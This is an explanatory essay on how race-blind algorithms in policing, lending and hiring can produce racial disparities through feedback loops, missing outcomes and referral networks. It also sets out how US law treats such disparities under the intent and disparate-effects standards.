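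next s = s + m(1 − s) − ls.

Subtracting B's equation from A's shows that each generation multiplies the gap by 1 − m − l. If m and l are both 10%, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16 after one generation and 12.8 after two. If people can build savings only with a loan, m is zero for everyone the lender refuses. If nobody loses savings either, the gap stays at 20 points indefinitely. An accurate rule of this kind cannot widen the gap while m and l are the same in both groups, but the gap can widen if they differ, for instance because people find well-paid jobs through friends who already have them.

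Past inequality can also reach a model through geography. Black residents of Boston tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents do, and a missed court date can lead to arrest. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white defendants, a similar pattern of distances and $10,000 to spend on rides to court at $5 a mile. Maximizing appearances brings in 730 more defendants, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides brings in 710 more. The uneven split under the first policy doesn't come from an error that better data could fix, so the city has to decide whether a more even split is worth 20 missed appearances.

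A difference in base rates can also be a reason for unequal treatment that helps minority groups. According to the race-aware diabetes model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients have a risk above the 1.5% screening threshold. To screen both groups at the overall rate of 85%, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of 1% and turn away Asian patients with a risk just under 2.5%.

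### Records that depend on where police look

The gap can grow when developers retrain one of these models on records that its own decisions helped to produce. Police patrols are the standard example, since officers record more crime in the places they visit. If the decisions had not affected the records and the population did not change, yearly retraining would leave the gap about the same size.

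Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 records in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more records, where the officers record ten new incidents. They would record just as many in the other district if they went there. After 30 days the records stand at 360 and 40, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 90% although crime has stayed equal. If the records had started at 51 and 49, they would have reached 351 and 49. A police chief who checked the forecasts against the new records would find them correct every day. If most residents of the first district are Black, a small historical disparity has become a large one without race entering the calculation.

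The starting imbalance doesn't have to come from prejudice. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a method for simulating such systems over time, notes that a short-lived rise in crime or an inaccurate prediction can set off the loop. It also cites a survey in which over 70% of police agencies reported using predictive crime maps.

The best-known software for this purpose came from PredPol, a company later called Geolitica. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, write as

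expected incidents in an area at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its earlier incidents, each at time tᵢ. The constant θ sets how strongly one incident raises the forecast, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens. The formula has no term for race. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol said that leaving out race data removed the possibility of the civil rights violations seen with rival products.

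In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Lum and Isaac combined public-health data on drug users with the census and estimated that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods.

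People don't necessarily commit drug crimes where they live, which could weaken Lum and Isaac's estimate. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, they reply that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. They add that their second finding doesn't rely on the estimate. When they let police find additional crime in the targeted places, the algorithm recommended those places more and more, and it would do so even if the first records had been representative. Their study was a simulation, however, and The Markup observed in 2021 that few independent researchers had tested predictive policing products empirically, because the companies had not published their raw data.

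### When the loop runs away and when it weakens

Ensign and colleagues analysed a less extreme policy than sending every patrol to the district with the most records. Each day the patrol goes to a district picked at random, with a probability equal to that district's share of the records. They modelled this as an urn that holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other. The colour of the ball drawn determines where the patrol goes. If the officers find a crime there, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. If they find none, only the drawn ball goes back.

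When the true crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share averages 60% and falls between about 50% and 70% in 19 runs out of 20. On average, then, this policy neither widens nor corrects the old imbalance, and the share does not converge on the equal split that the true rates imply.

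Even a slight difference in crime rates can eventually send all patrols to one district. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens if a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, because the second gains more records per visit and those records bring more visits. The drift can be very slow. If both districts start with 50 records, the second will have about 7,900 by the time the first has 5,000. The second will then get 61% of the patrols with 52% of the crime, after some 120,000 visits. In their simulation with Oakland's figures, which assumed several incidents a day and let old records expire, patrols converged on one district within 1,000 days. That district would have received 56.7% of patrols if they had been split between the two busiest districts in proportion to estimated drug use.

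Reports from the public weaken the loop, because residents can call the police wherever the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for how patrols are divided when the records mix these reports with police discoveries. With their Oakland estimates and equal weight on both kinds of record, it gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols where 56.7% would be right. When the other district is picked at random, the busier one gets about 66% where 61% would be right. Those errors are much smaller, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which covers systems including a knife-crime model used by West Midlands Police in England, warns that reporting habits vary.

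The type of crime matters for the same reason. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) justifies predicting serious violent offences in its Pittsburgh field experiment on the ground that victims' reports depend less on whether police are nearby. Officers have more discretion over drug arrests, so Oakland's drug records were an unfavourable test of the software.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran PredPol and two other systems on crime data from Baltimore. In most scenarios, treatment became steadily less equal unless crime patterns shifted and drew police to other neighbourhoods. This growing inequality appeared in fewer scenarios between racial groups than between neighbourhoods. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate than the alternatives, but its treatment of different areas usually became unequal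 faster, which results from the first months would not have shown.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no data on race. Suppose the patrol goes to district A with probability p and to district B with probability 1 − p. The software keeps a record from A with probability 1 − p and a record from B with probability p, which means discarding more records from the place that police visit more. If λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the expected new records are

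from A: p × λ(A) × (1 − p)

from B: (1 − p) × λ(B) × p

The factor p(1 − p) is common to both lines, so the records accumulate in the ratio of the true crime rates. In simulations, the corrected urn converged to the right split, and PredPol fed with corrected records fluctuated around it. The method assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. It fails if the patrol never visits one of them, as in the example with 360 and 40 records, because that district then produces no records to keep or discard.

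Fraud investigations can create the same loop, since inspectors find fraud only among the people they inspect. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that agencies usually train fraud-detection models on past enforcement, which has fallen more heavily on poor and minority households. But his main case, the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, is a poor test of race-blind rules because that system penalised people for having a second nationality.

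### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Employers see the work only of people they hire, and courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only after releasing him. The training data therefore lack outcomes for everyone whom an earlier decision rejected or detained.

The race-blind lender described earlier gave everyone in one district a score of 10.2% and refused anyone above 8%. Suppose a large employer opens there and the true risk of default drops to 5%. The lender makes no loans in the district, so it collects no evidence of the change, and next year's model is trained only on the old loans. If the lender had instead approved people because their score was too low, their defaults would have raised the score in the next model. Mistaken refusals can last for years because they produce no such data. If four fifths of one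 racial group live in the district, that group bears most of the uncorrected mistakes. The disparity persists as long as the lender keeps refusing, even after its cause has gone, but it doesn't grow in the way the patrol records did.

Missing outcomes can also make a group look less risky than it is. If a loan officer rejects most applicants from a district but approves a few with excellent references, those borrowers will probably repay more often than the rejected applicants would have. A model trained on these loans with no record of the references will then underestimate the district's risk. A lender can't tell from its approved loans alone whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

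One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the score would reject. With 200 such loans in the district, the lender should see about 20 defaults if the old score is still accurate and about 10 if the risk has fallen to 5%. That difference is usually large enough to show which is true, but the lender has to accept the extra defaults. Some hiring algorithms similarly select candidates for interviews because there is little data about them.

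### Race-blind hiring through friends

The mechanisms described so far depend on an initial inequality or error. Okafor (2020), in *Seeing Through Color Blindness*, describes a labour market in which race-blind hiring produces a racial gap between groups that begin equal. Half of the workers in each group are highly productive. Employers cannot observe race and learn how productive a worker is only after hiring him. When an employer finds that a worker is highly productive, he offers a job to one of that worker's friends, because highly productive workers tend to know others like them. People in both groups are equally likely to have a friend to refer and equally inclined to make friends within their own group.

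If w is a group's share of the workforce and ψ the strength of that inclination, the chance that a worker's friend belongs to the same group is

φ = wψ / (wψ + (1 − w)(1 − ψ)).

At ψ = 0.5 people make friends without regard to group, and at ψ = 1 they make friends only within their own group. Let the majority be two thirds of the workforce and ψ be 2/3 for everyone. Then φ is 0.8 for majority workers and 0.5 for minority workers. The majority receives 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the referral offers, and the minority, a third of the workforce, receives 0.3. The results are unequal even though ψ is the same for both groups, because majority workers meet more people from their own group. The minority's shortfall disappears if ψ is 0.5 or 1.

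Referred workers also earn more in the model because employers expect them to be better. Fewer referrals therefore mean lower average pay. The minority can offset this by having more friends to refer or by keeping more closely to its own group. But when the other settings are 0.8, no number of friends is enough once the majority exceeds about 63% of the workforce. Okafor does not claim that a majority always does better, and he names white South Africans as a minority that did not start out equal.

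He then estimated the effect using an American survey in which more than 90,000 school pupils named their friends. He put the gap in expected wages at up to 3.2%, to the disadvantage of Black workers, and calls this a lower bound because the model leaves out prejudice and past discrimination. The figure deserves less confidence than the theory, because it treats school friendships as a guide to adult job contacts and depends on how strongly productive people befriend one another, which the survey didn't measure. The survey also indicated that Black pupils kept to their own group much more than white pupils did, with ψ at 0.82 against 0.55. With Okafor's estimates, the referral formula gives Black workers about 38% of the offers when they make up 30% of the workforce, yet his wage calculation still puts them behind. *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness* (Okafor, 2025), written for general readers,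 suggests that colour-blind policies may create inequality more pervasively than the "old boy network" does, but these estimates can't support a claim that strong.

If an employer's ranking tool counts a referral in an applicant's favour, its rankings will reflect the racial difference in who gets referred, even if the tool ignores race and rates every referral identically.

Okafor's model ends after one round of referrals, but the example can be extended. If the people who received offers make the next referrals, the minority receives 20% of majority workers' referrals and 50% of minority workers' referrals. Its share falls from 33.3% to 30%, then 29%, and settles at about 28.6%. The gap grows for a few rounds and then levels off because majority workers still give a fifth of their referrals to the minority, however few minority workers the firms employ, an inflow that the district with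 40 records did not have.

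## Proving that someone meant to discriminate

Nobody in Okafor's labour market wants the minority to receive fewer offers. A lawsuit under the intent standard would therefore fail, however large the gap in offers, because a plaintiff has to prove that someone made the decision at least partly because of race. In three cases between 1976 and 1979, the Supreme Court set out what people suing the government must show to prove this.

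### A police test, a rezoning and a hiring preference

Applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a verbal test called Test 21. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Two rejected Black applicants challenged the test but did not claim that anyone had designed it to exclude them. Scores were related to results in the 17-week training course, but nobody had shown that they predicted performance as an officer. An appeals court found the test unconstitutional because of its unequal effect.

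In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that a racially unequal effect does not by itself make an official act unconstitutional. A plaintiff must also prove a discriminatory purpose. The justices thought the opposite rule would threaten a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more heavily, and they left any extension of that rule to legislatures. Judges could still infer purpose from all the relevant facts, including the unequal effect. Here the other facts weighed against finding a discriminatory purpose, since the department had actively sought Black recruits and 44% of those it had hired since August 1969 were Black.

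The kinds of evidence that can establish purpose come from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb with 27 Black residents out of 64,000, refused to rezone 15 acres for 190 subsidised homes that would probably have been racially integrated. Plaintiffs do not have to show that race was the only reason for a decision, or even the main one. It is enough that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor". They can point to:

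- how much more heavily the decision falls on one race;
- the history behind it, especially earlier decisions taken for discriminatory reasons;
- the events leading up to it, such as a sudden zoning change after officials hear of plans for integrated housing;
- departures from the usual procedure;
- departures from the usual criteria, when the factors officials normally treat as important favour the opposite result;
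- minutes, reports and statements from the time and, in rare cases, testimony from the officials themselves.

If the plaintiffs prove a racial motive, the government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. Arlington Heights didn't need that defence. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, followed its normal procedure and applied a long-standing policy on where apartments could go. Some residents who spoke against the project may have been hostile to minorities, but the courts found no proof that their hostility had motivated the officials.

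An unequal effect is enough to prove intent by itself only when it is extreme. In one nineteenth-century case, San Francisco gave laundry permits to all but one of the white applicants and to none of more than 200 Chinese applicants. In a 1960 case, Alabama had redrawn a city's boundary into a 28-sided figure that removed 395 of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a law will have an unequal effect is not the same as intending that effect. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil-service jobs, and fewer than 2% of its veterans were women. Legislators could hardly have failed to foresee that the law would favour men, but the Court upheld it because discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite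 of" it. The same definition applies to claims of racial discrimination.

### Why strong statistics failed in McCleskey

In 1978 a Georgia court sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. McCleskey argued that Georgia imposed the death penalty in a racially discriminatory way. His evidence was a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 murder cases from the 1970s. The Supreme Court describes the study in detail in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987).

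| Defendant | Victim | Prosecutor sought the death penalty | Defendant received a death sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | 70% | 22% |
| white | white | 32% | 8% |
| Black | Black | 15% | 1% |
| white | Black | 19% | 3% |

Ignoring the victim's race would have hidden this pattern. Overall, 4% of Black defendants were sentenced to death, compared with 7% of white defendants. The rate was lower for Black defendants because most of them had Black victims, and people who killed Black victims were rarely sentenced to death.

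Killings of white victims might also have been worse crimes on average, for example because more of them happened during robberies, so the researchers adjusted for other features of each case. In a model with 39 non-racial variables, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants whose victims were white. The Court's opinion describes these defendants as 4.3 times "as likely" to receive one, which overstates the result. If a defendant would have a 10% chance of a death sentence for killing a Black victim, which is odds of 1 to 9, the odds for killing a white victim would be 4.3 to 9, a chance of about 32%. The defendant's own race mattered much less, with an odds multiplier of 1.1.

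A larger model with 230 variables sorted the cases into eight ranges by the seriousness of the crime. Race made little difference in the most serious cases, where juries nearly always chose death, or in the least serious, where they never did. In the middle ranges, which included McCleskey's case, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with Black victims. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, calculated that 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death in such cases would have been spared if their victims had been Black.

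The trial judge had found the study unreliable. Some records were incomplete, and adding 20 more variables made the effect of race much less statistically significant. He also misread the largest model's r², which was below 0.48, as meaning that the model failed to predict half the cases. In fact, r² measures how much of the variation a model accounts for. A study can estimate the average effect of race well without predicting what each jury will do.

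The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid despite these criticisms. McCleskey still lost, by five votes to four, because he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. His own expert had testified that statistics could not show whether this was true for an individual defendant.

Courts accept statistics as proof of intent in jury selection and employment cases. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, explained that those figures describe one jury commission or one employer, which applies a limited set of criteria and can be asked to explain itself. Baldus's figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each with different members and free to consider almost anything about the defendant. Courts don't question jurors about their verdicts, and Powell thought it wrong to make prosecutors defend choices from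 years earlier. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, he required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it. The claim against the state itself failed under *Feeney*, since nothing showed that legislators had kept the death penalty because of its racial effect.

Powell also worried that other defendants would bring similar claims about prison sentences, other ethnic groups or even physical attractiveness. Brennan answered that this seemed to suggest "a fear of too much justice". According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, Powell later said his vote in the case was the one he would most have liked to change.

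Much of Justice Powell's reasoning in McCleskey v. Kemp doesn't apply to a scoring model. The model applies a single rule to every applicant, its inputs are on record, and its owner can be questioned about it, so a court can attribute a pattern in its decisions to one organisation. An expert can also change an applicant's race and run the decision again, which nobody could do with McCleskey's jury. But if the model is race-blind, the result will be the same every time, and the lender can truthfully say that no applicant would have fared differently if only the race on their record had changed. Any proof of intent then has to come from the reasons people had for building or keeping the model.

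### Four lenders and their records

Suppose four lenders each belong to a state government, so the constitutional rule applies to them directly. Private lenders face a similar rule under civil rights statutes.

A lender that secretly adds race to its model has classified applicants by race, so applicants who sue don't have to prove hostility. The lender would need an exceptionally strong justification even if it had meant to help them. The code or a list of the model's inputs would prove the case, as would a test in which an applicant's score changed with the race entered. That evidence is hard to get because applicants see only decisions, but the approval rates might reveal that the lender used race. In the earlier district example, a model given race led the lender to refuse all of group B and none of group A, a pattern as stark as the one in the laundry permits.

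At another lender, a manager who wants fewer Black borrowers adds the district to the model because its residents are mostly Black. This lender is liable too, although its model fully complies with the race-blind rule. A 2026 federal credit rule also covers proxies that lenders use intentionally. The best evidence would be an e-mail giving the manager's reason, but the list from *Arlington Heights* includes other kinds. There might be logs of an analyst testing dozens of inputs for their correlation with race and keeping the strongest, or of the district being added a month after approvals of Black applicants rose. If the lender normally keeps an input only when it improves accuracy by a set amount, and the district didn't, then keeping it departed from the lender's usual criteria.

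This lender could argue that its ordinary procedure would have chosen the district anyway. Software makes that defence easier to check than it would have been for Arlington Heights, because an expert can repeat the selection without the manager's intervention. The result may depend on which old loans the computer samples. The defence is strong if the model includes the district in 90 of 100 repetitions, but if it does so in only 40, the lender has probably failed to prove it.

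A lender that learns its model approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and keeps using it, is in the same position as the Massachusetts legislators in *Feeney*. It knows about the disparity and tolerates it, which is not enough to prove intent. Records showing that the lender rejected an equally accurate model with a smaller gap would help the applicants' case, since that choice calls for an explanation. But the lender could offer an innocent one, such as the cost of switching.

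A lender that knowingly left a racial gap alone could also cite legal advice. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) set out the Justice Department's view that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, a lender that switched models to narrow the gap would face more legal risk under the intent standard than one that knowingly left it alone.

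The last lender never calculates its approval rates by race, so nobody there can have acted because of a gap they did not know about. But the Supreme Court noted in *Davis* that courts had sometimes inferred a discriminatory purpose in jury selection when no Black people served and the commissioners had not tried to find out which Black residents were eligible. An e-mail telling staff not to run the analysis might support a similar argument, although it would mainly show that the sender suspected a gap, and even knowing about one is not enough to prove intent. The standard therefore gives lenders a reason not to check for gaps, because a report on disparities can only add to the evidence against them.

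### Whose intent counts

These examples assume that the people who built the model also used it. Often one company's engineers choose the label and inputs, the company sells the software, and a lender or employer sets the cut-off. If an engineer picked a proxy to exclude Black applicants, and a state lender bought the model without knowing this, the lender didn't act because of race. In *Arlington Heights*, the Court likewise didn't attribute the hostile residents' motives to the officials. The Constitution generally doesn't bind the private vendor, so a rejected applicant may have no constitutional claim against anyone, though civil rights statutes may still apply to the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is testing how far those statutes apply to a company that sells screening software.

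Conversely, an honest vendor may let customers choose which districts to include, and a lender may use that setting to keep Black borrowers out. The lender is then liable because it both had the intent and made the decision. Intent is harder to prove when knowledge is scattered within an organisation. One analyst may know that an input tracks race, while the manager who approves it looks only at accuracy. Neither chose the input for its racial effect, even though the organisation as a whole had all the facts.

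Banks and colleagues argue that AI systems have no intent, and call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to developing or deploying them. One of their reasons is that complex models are hard to explain in a way that would let a court infer what a person intended. This criticism goes too far in the cases of the lender with the secret race column and the manager who chose the district to keep Black borrowers out, whose reasons would be in e-mails and logs however complicated the model was.

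The criticism applies better when training produces the proxy without anyone choosing it. In the district example, training added 0.024 to the district's weight because group membership helped to predict default. Race is the reason for that addition in a causal sense, but the training procedure only reduced prediction errors, and nobody selected the weight for its effect on group B. Since *Feeney* concerns the reasons people act on, the weight falls outside the standard unless somebody later keeps it because it excludes members of group B.

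### Reasons to require intent

The main moral argument is that discrimination is wrong because of the reason behind it. A lender who refuses someone out of contempt for her race insults her in a way that a lender applying a neutral cut-off does not, even if both send the same rejection letter. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Davis*. It said that white applicants who failed Test 21 would have had no constitutional complaint, and it saw no reason why a Black applicant with the same score should have one merely because more Black applicants failed.

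Brennan's dissent in *McCleskey* offers one reply by quoting the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who described the significance that Americans attach to race as "irrational and often outside their awareness". People who don't know their own reasons leave no record of them. The moral argument for requiring proof of intent also explains whom to blame better than it explains why a harmful practice should continue once someone discovers it. A court could order a lender to change its model without calling anyone there a racist.

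A second argument is that statistical gaps have many innocent causes. Applicants differ in age, schooling and income, and a gap in an employer's figures may have arisen before anyone applied. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on this point, and it is a good reason not to infer a motive from raw approval rates. It is weaker once researchers have adjusted for the other explanations, as Baldus did. Brennan pointed out that the Court had accepted a year earlier that a regression can support an employment claim without including every conceivable variable. A lender's model also has a fixed list of inputs, so an analyst can check how much each contributes to the gap, but can't tell from those figures whether anyone wanted it.

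Defenders of the standard also fear quotas. If a gap alone could make an employer liable, the safest course would be to hire by race until the gap disappeared. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than the others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The example shows that the pressure is real, but employers who give in to it can lose in court. By the Office's own account, employment law does not impose liability for a gap alone, since an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

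The Office would keep unequal effects as evidence to "smoke out" employers who hide their motives, and would impose liability only where those effects strongly suggest intent. That could expose the manager who added the district to exclude Black borrowers, but it would do nothing about a lender that kept its model despite the gap or never checked for one.

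## Detecting unequal effects without proof of intent

Under the effects standard, a claimant doesn't have to prove intent to discriminate, so the standard can apply to a lender that kept its model despite a known racial disparity or never checked for one. The standard entered American law through a dispute over jobs at a power station.

### The diploma rule at Duke Power

In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for every department except Labor at its Dan River plant in North Carolina. It employed Black workers only in Labor, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. When the company stopped restricting Black workers to Labor in 1965, it made the diploma a condition for transferring out of that department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, it also began requiring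 new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. About half of all high-school graduates would have missed the pass marks.

These rules applied to everyone, but 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in the new requirements, and the company was paying two thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school.

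In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer had good intentions. The company had never studied whether its diploma and test requirements were related to job performance. A vice president testified only that they would improve the workforce in general. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to perform well, and those without diplomas had been promoted at about the same rate as other white employees.

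Burger also wrote that Title VII did not entitle anyone to a job because of past discrimination, and that it prohibited preferences for any group, including minorities. Employers could keep testing applicants, as long as the tests "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The ruling interpreted a statute, not the Constitution, which is why similar evidence about a police test failed in a constitutional challenge five years later in *Washington v. Davis*.

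### Three steps and who has to prove them

An employment claim now has three steps under the statute, as the Office of Legal Counsel describes it. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a racial disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

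The requirement to name a practice comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other staff mostly white. The Supreme Court held that those totals did not show which hiring practice had produced the difference. It also left the workers with the burden of persuading a court that the employer's justification was inadequate. In 1991, Congress shifted that burden to employers, who now have to prove their justification, but kept the requirement to name a practice.

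Software makes it easier in one respect to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, since a score with a fixed cut-off is a single practice. A claimant may not know which of 200 inputs produced the disparity, but Title VII lets a court treat a process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. If a firm uses a score to choose whom to interview and managers then choose among those people, the score still counts as a separate practice. In a similar case, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because the people who failed it never reached the later stage.

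In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, applies the second step to software that scores résumés. Burrows thinks the legal test for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A vendor's accuracy figures show this only if the label the software predicts measures what the job requires, and supervisors' ratings may not.

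### The same gap with and without the degree

Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparity. An employer that selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants fails the rule, because the ratio of the selection rates is 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67. Model A from the lending example would also fail (50 ÷ 70 = 0.71), while Model B would pass (58 ÷ 68 = 0.85).

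The ratio doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap, so courts also look at statistical significance. With selection rates p₁ and p₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and an overall selection rate p,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.10 / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.002) ≈ 5.2.

If race had nothing to do with selection, a gap this large would arise about once in four million such rounds. With 10 applicants from each group and selections of three and two, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be about 0.5, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Conversely, a firm that selects 30% of 100,000 white applicants and 29% of 100,000 Black applicants passes the four-fifths rule easily, even though z is 4.9. The rule's result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 95% of one group and 85% of another has an approval ratio of 0.89, although it refuses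 the second group three times as often.

The Guidelines may not last. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines as part of a wider attack on the effects standard, with a final rule projected for November 2026. According to the EEOC's summary, the rescission would not change how other agencies apply them.

Suppose 600 of the white applicants and 400 of the Black applicants hold a degree, and the employer selects a random half of the degree holders and nobody else.

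| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a degree | 600 | 400 |
| Selected, with a degree | 300 | 200 |
| Selected, without a degree | 0 | 0 |
| Selection rate among degree holders | 50% | 50% |

A regression that controls for the degree will show no effect of race, while one that leaves it out will show a racial gap of 10 points. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor has to know whether the job needs the degree to choose between them.

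If the job is nursing and the "degree" is a licence that the law requires, the auditor should control for it. Otherwise the auditor would attribute a difference in who holds a licence to the employer's selection, an error called omitted-variable bias, or controlling for too little. If the job is packing boxes in a warehouse, controlling for the degree hides the practice that creates the disparity. Statisticians call this included-variable bias, or controlling for too much. Duke Power's figures would have passed such an audit, because the new rules treated workers with the same diplomas and test results alike.

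Most inputs are more job-related than an irrelevant diploma but less so than a nursing licence. Suppose 60% of applicants with a degree would do the job well, compared with 50% of those without. An employer that requires a degree then gets 300 good workers from its 500 selections, compared with 275 if it chose at random from all 2,000 applicants. The requirement adds 25 good workers and moves 50 places from Black to white applicants. A court has to decide whether that gain amounts to business necessity, which a regression can't establish. If a claimant produces a short work-sample test that would select 260 white and 240 Black applicants, 310 of whom would do well, the degree requirement fails at the third step even if it passed the second.

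Jongbin Jung, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues have proposed a way to account for each input only to the extent that it predicts job performance. An auditor estimates how likely each applicant is to do the job well, then compares people with the same estimate, whatever their other characteristics. Suppose that 100 white and 300 Black applicants without a degree have enough experience to match the degree holders' estimate of 60%. Each group then has 700 applicants with that estimate. The employer selected 300 of the white applicants (43%) and 200 of the Black applicants (29%), a gap of 14 percentage points that did not appear when controlling for the degree. Any label bias in the estimates will also affect this comparison.

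### Discrimination passed on from earlier decisions

To address this problem of controls, the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas define total discrimination as the gap in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. Part of it is direct discrimination, in which the decision-maker treats two people with identical records differently because of their group. The rest is systemic discrimination, which arises because equally qualified people have different records, often as a result of earlier decisions by others.

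To put numbers on it, suppose that 500 applicants in each group can do the job, and that a degree has no connection with that ability. Among the able applicants, d is the share with a degree and h is the chance that a degree holder gets selected. The subscripts w and b mark the groups. The total gap splits into two parts:

d_w h_w − d_b h_b = d_b(h_w − h_b) + (d_w − d_b)h_w

The first term is direct discrimination, weighted by the share of Black applicants who have a record it applies to. The second term is systemic discrimination. For the employer above, h is 0.5 for both groups, so the direct part is zero and the systemic part is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 10 points. If the employer instead picked 50% of white degree holders and 40% of Black degree holders, the able applicants' selection rates would be 30% and 16%. Of that 14-point gap, 4 points would be direct and 10 systemic.

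The split depends partly on which group's records are used. With white applicants' records as the baseline, the direct part becomes 6 points and the systemic part 8, though the total stays at 14. An analyst who reports only one version can make the current employer look more or less responsible.

Researchers usually look for discrimination by sending employers identical applications under names that suggest different races. This method detects only direct discrimination, because both groups have the same record. Experimenters can add a second round in which applicants hired in the first round list more experience. A racial gap can then appear in the second round even if the second employer ignores names.

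Measuring total discrimination in real decisions is harder because it requires knowing how qualified people are, including those who were turned away. A lender can learn this by approving a few rejected applicants at random. Where cases go to officials at random and some officials are more lenient, researchers can use the lenient officials' results to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter officials refused.

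The answer also depends on when one measures qualification. If only degree holders can do the job and we measure applicants' ability on the day they apply, equally qualified applicants have equal chances and total discrimination is zero. The 10-point gap returns if we instead measure what applicants could have learned had they all gone to good schools. Bohren, Hull and Imas allow for both choices, and treat unequal opportunities to develop skills as one source of systemic discrimination. An employer can reasonably reply that it needs workers who can do the job now, but this reply is weaker when applicants already have the skill and lack only the certificate.

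A gap doesn't show who created it, whether the employer could remove it at a reasonable cost, or which people lost out. In the warehouse case, if the employer had selected 500 people at random from all 2,000 applicants, about 250 would have been Black. Fifty Black applicants missed out because of the degree rule, but nobody could identify them.

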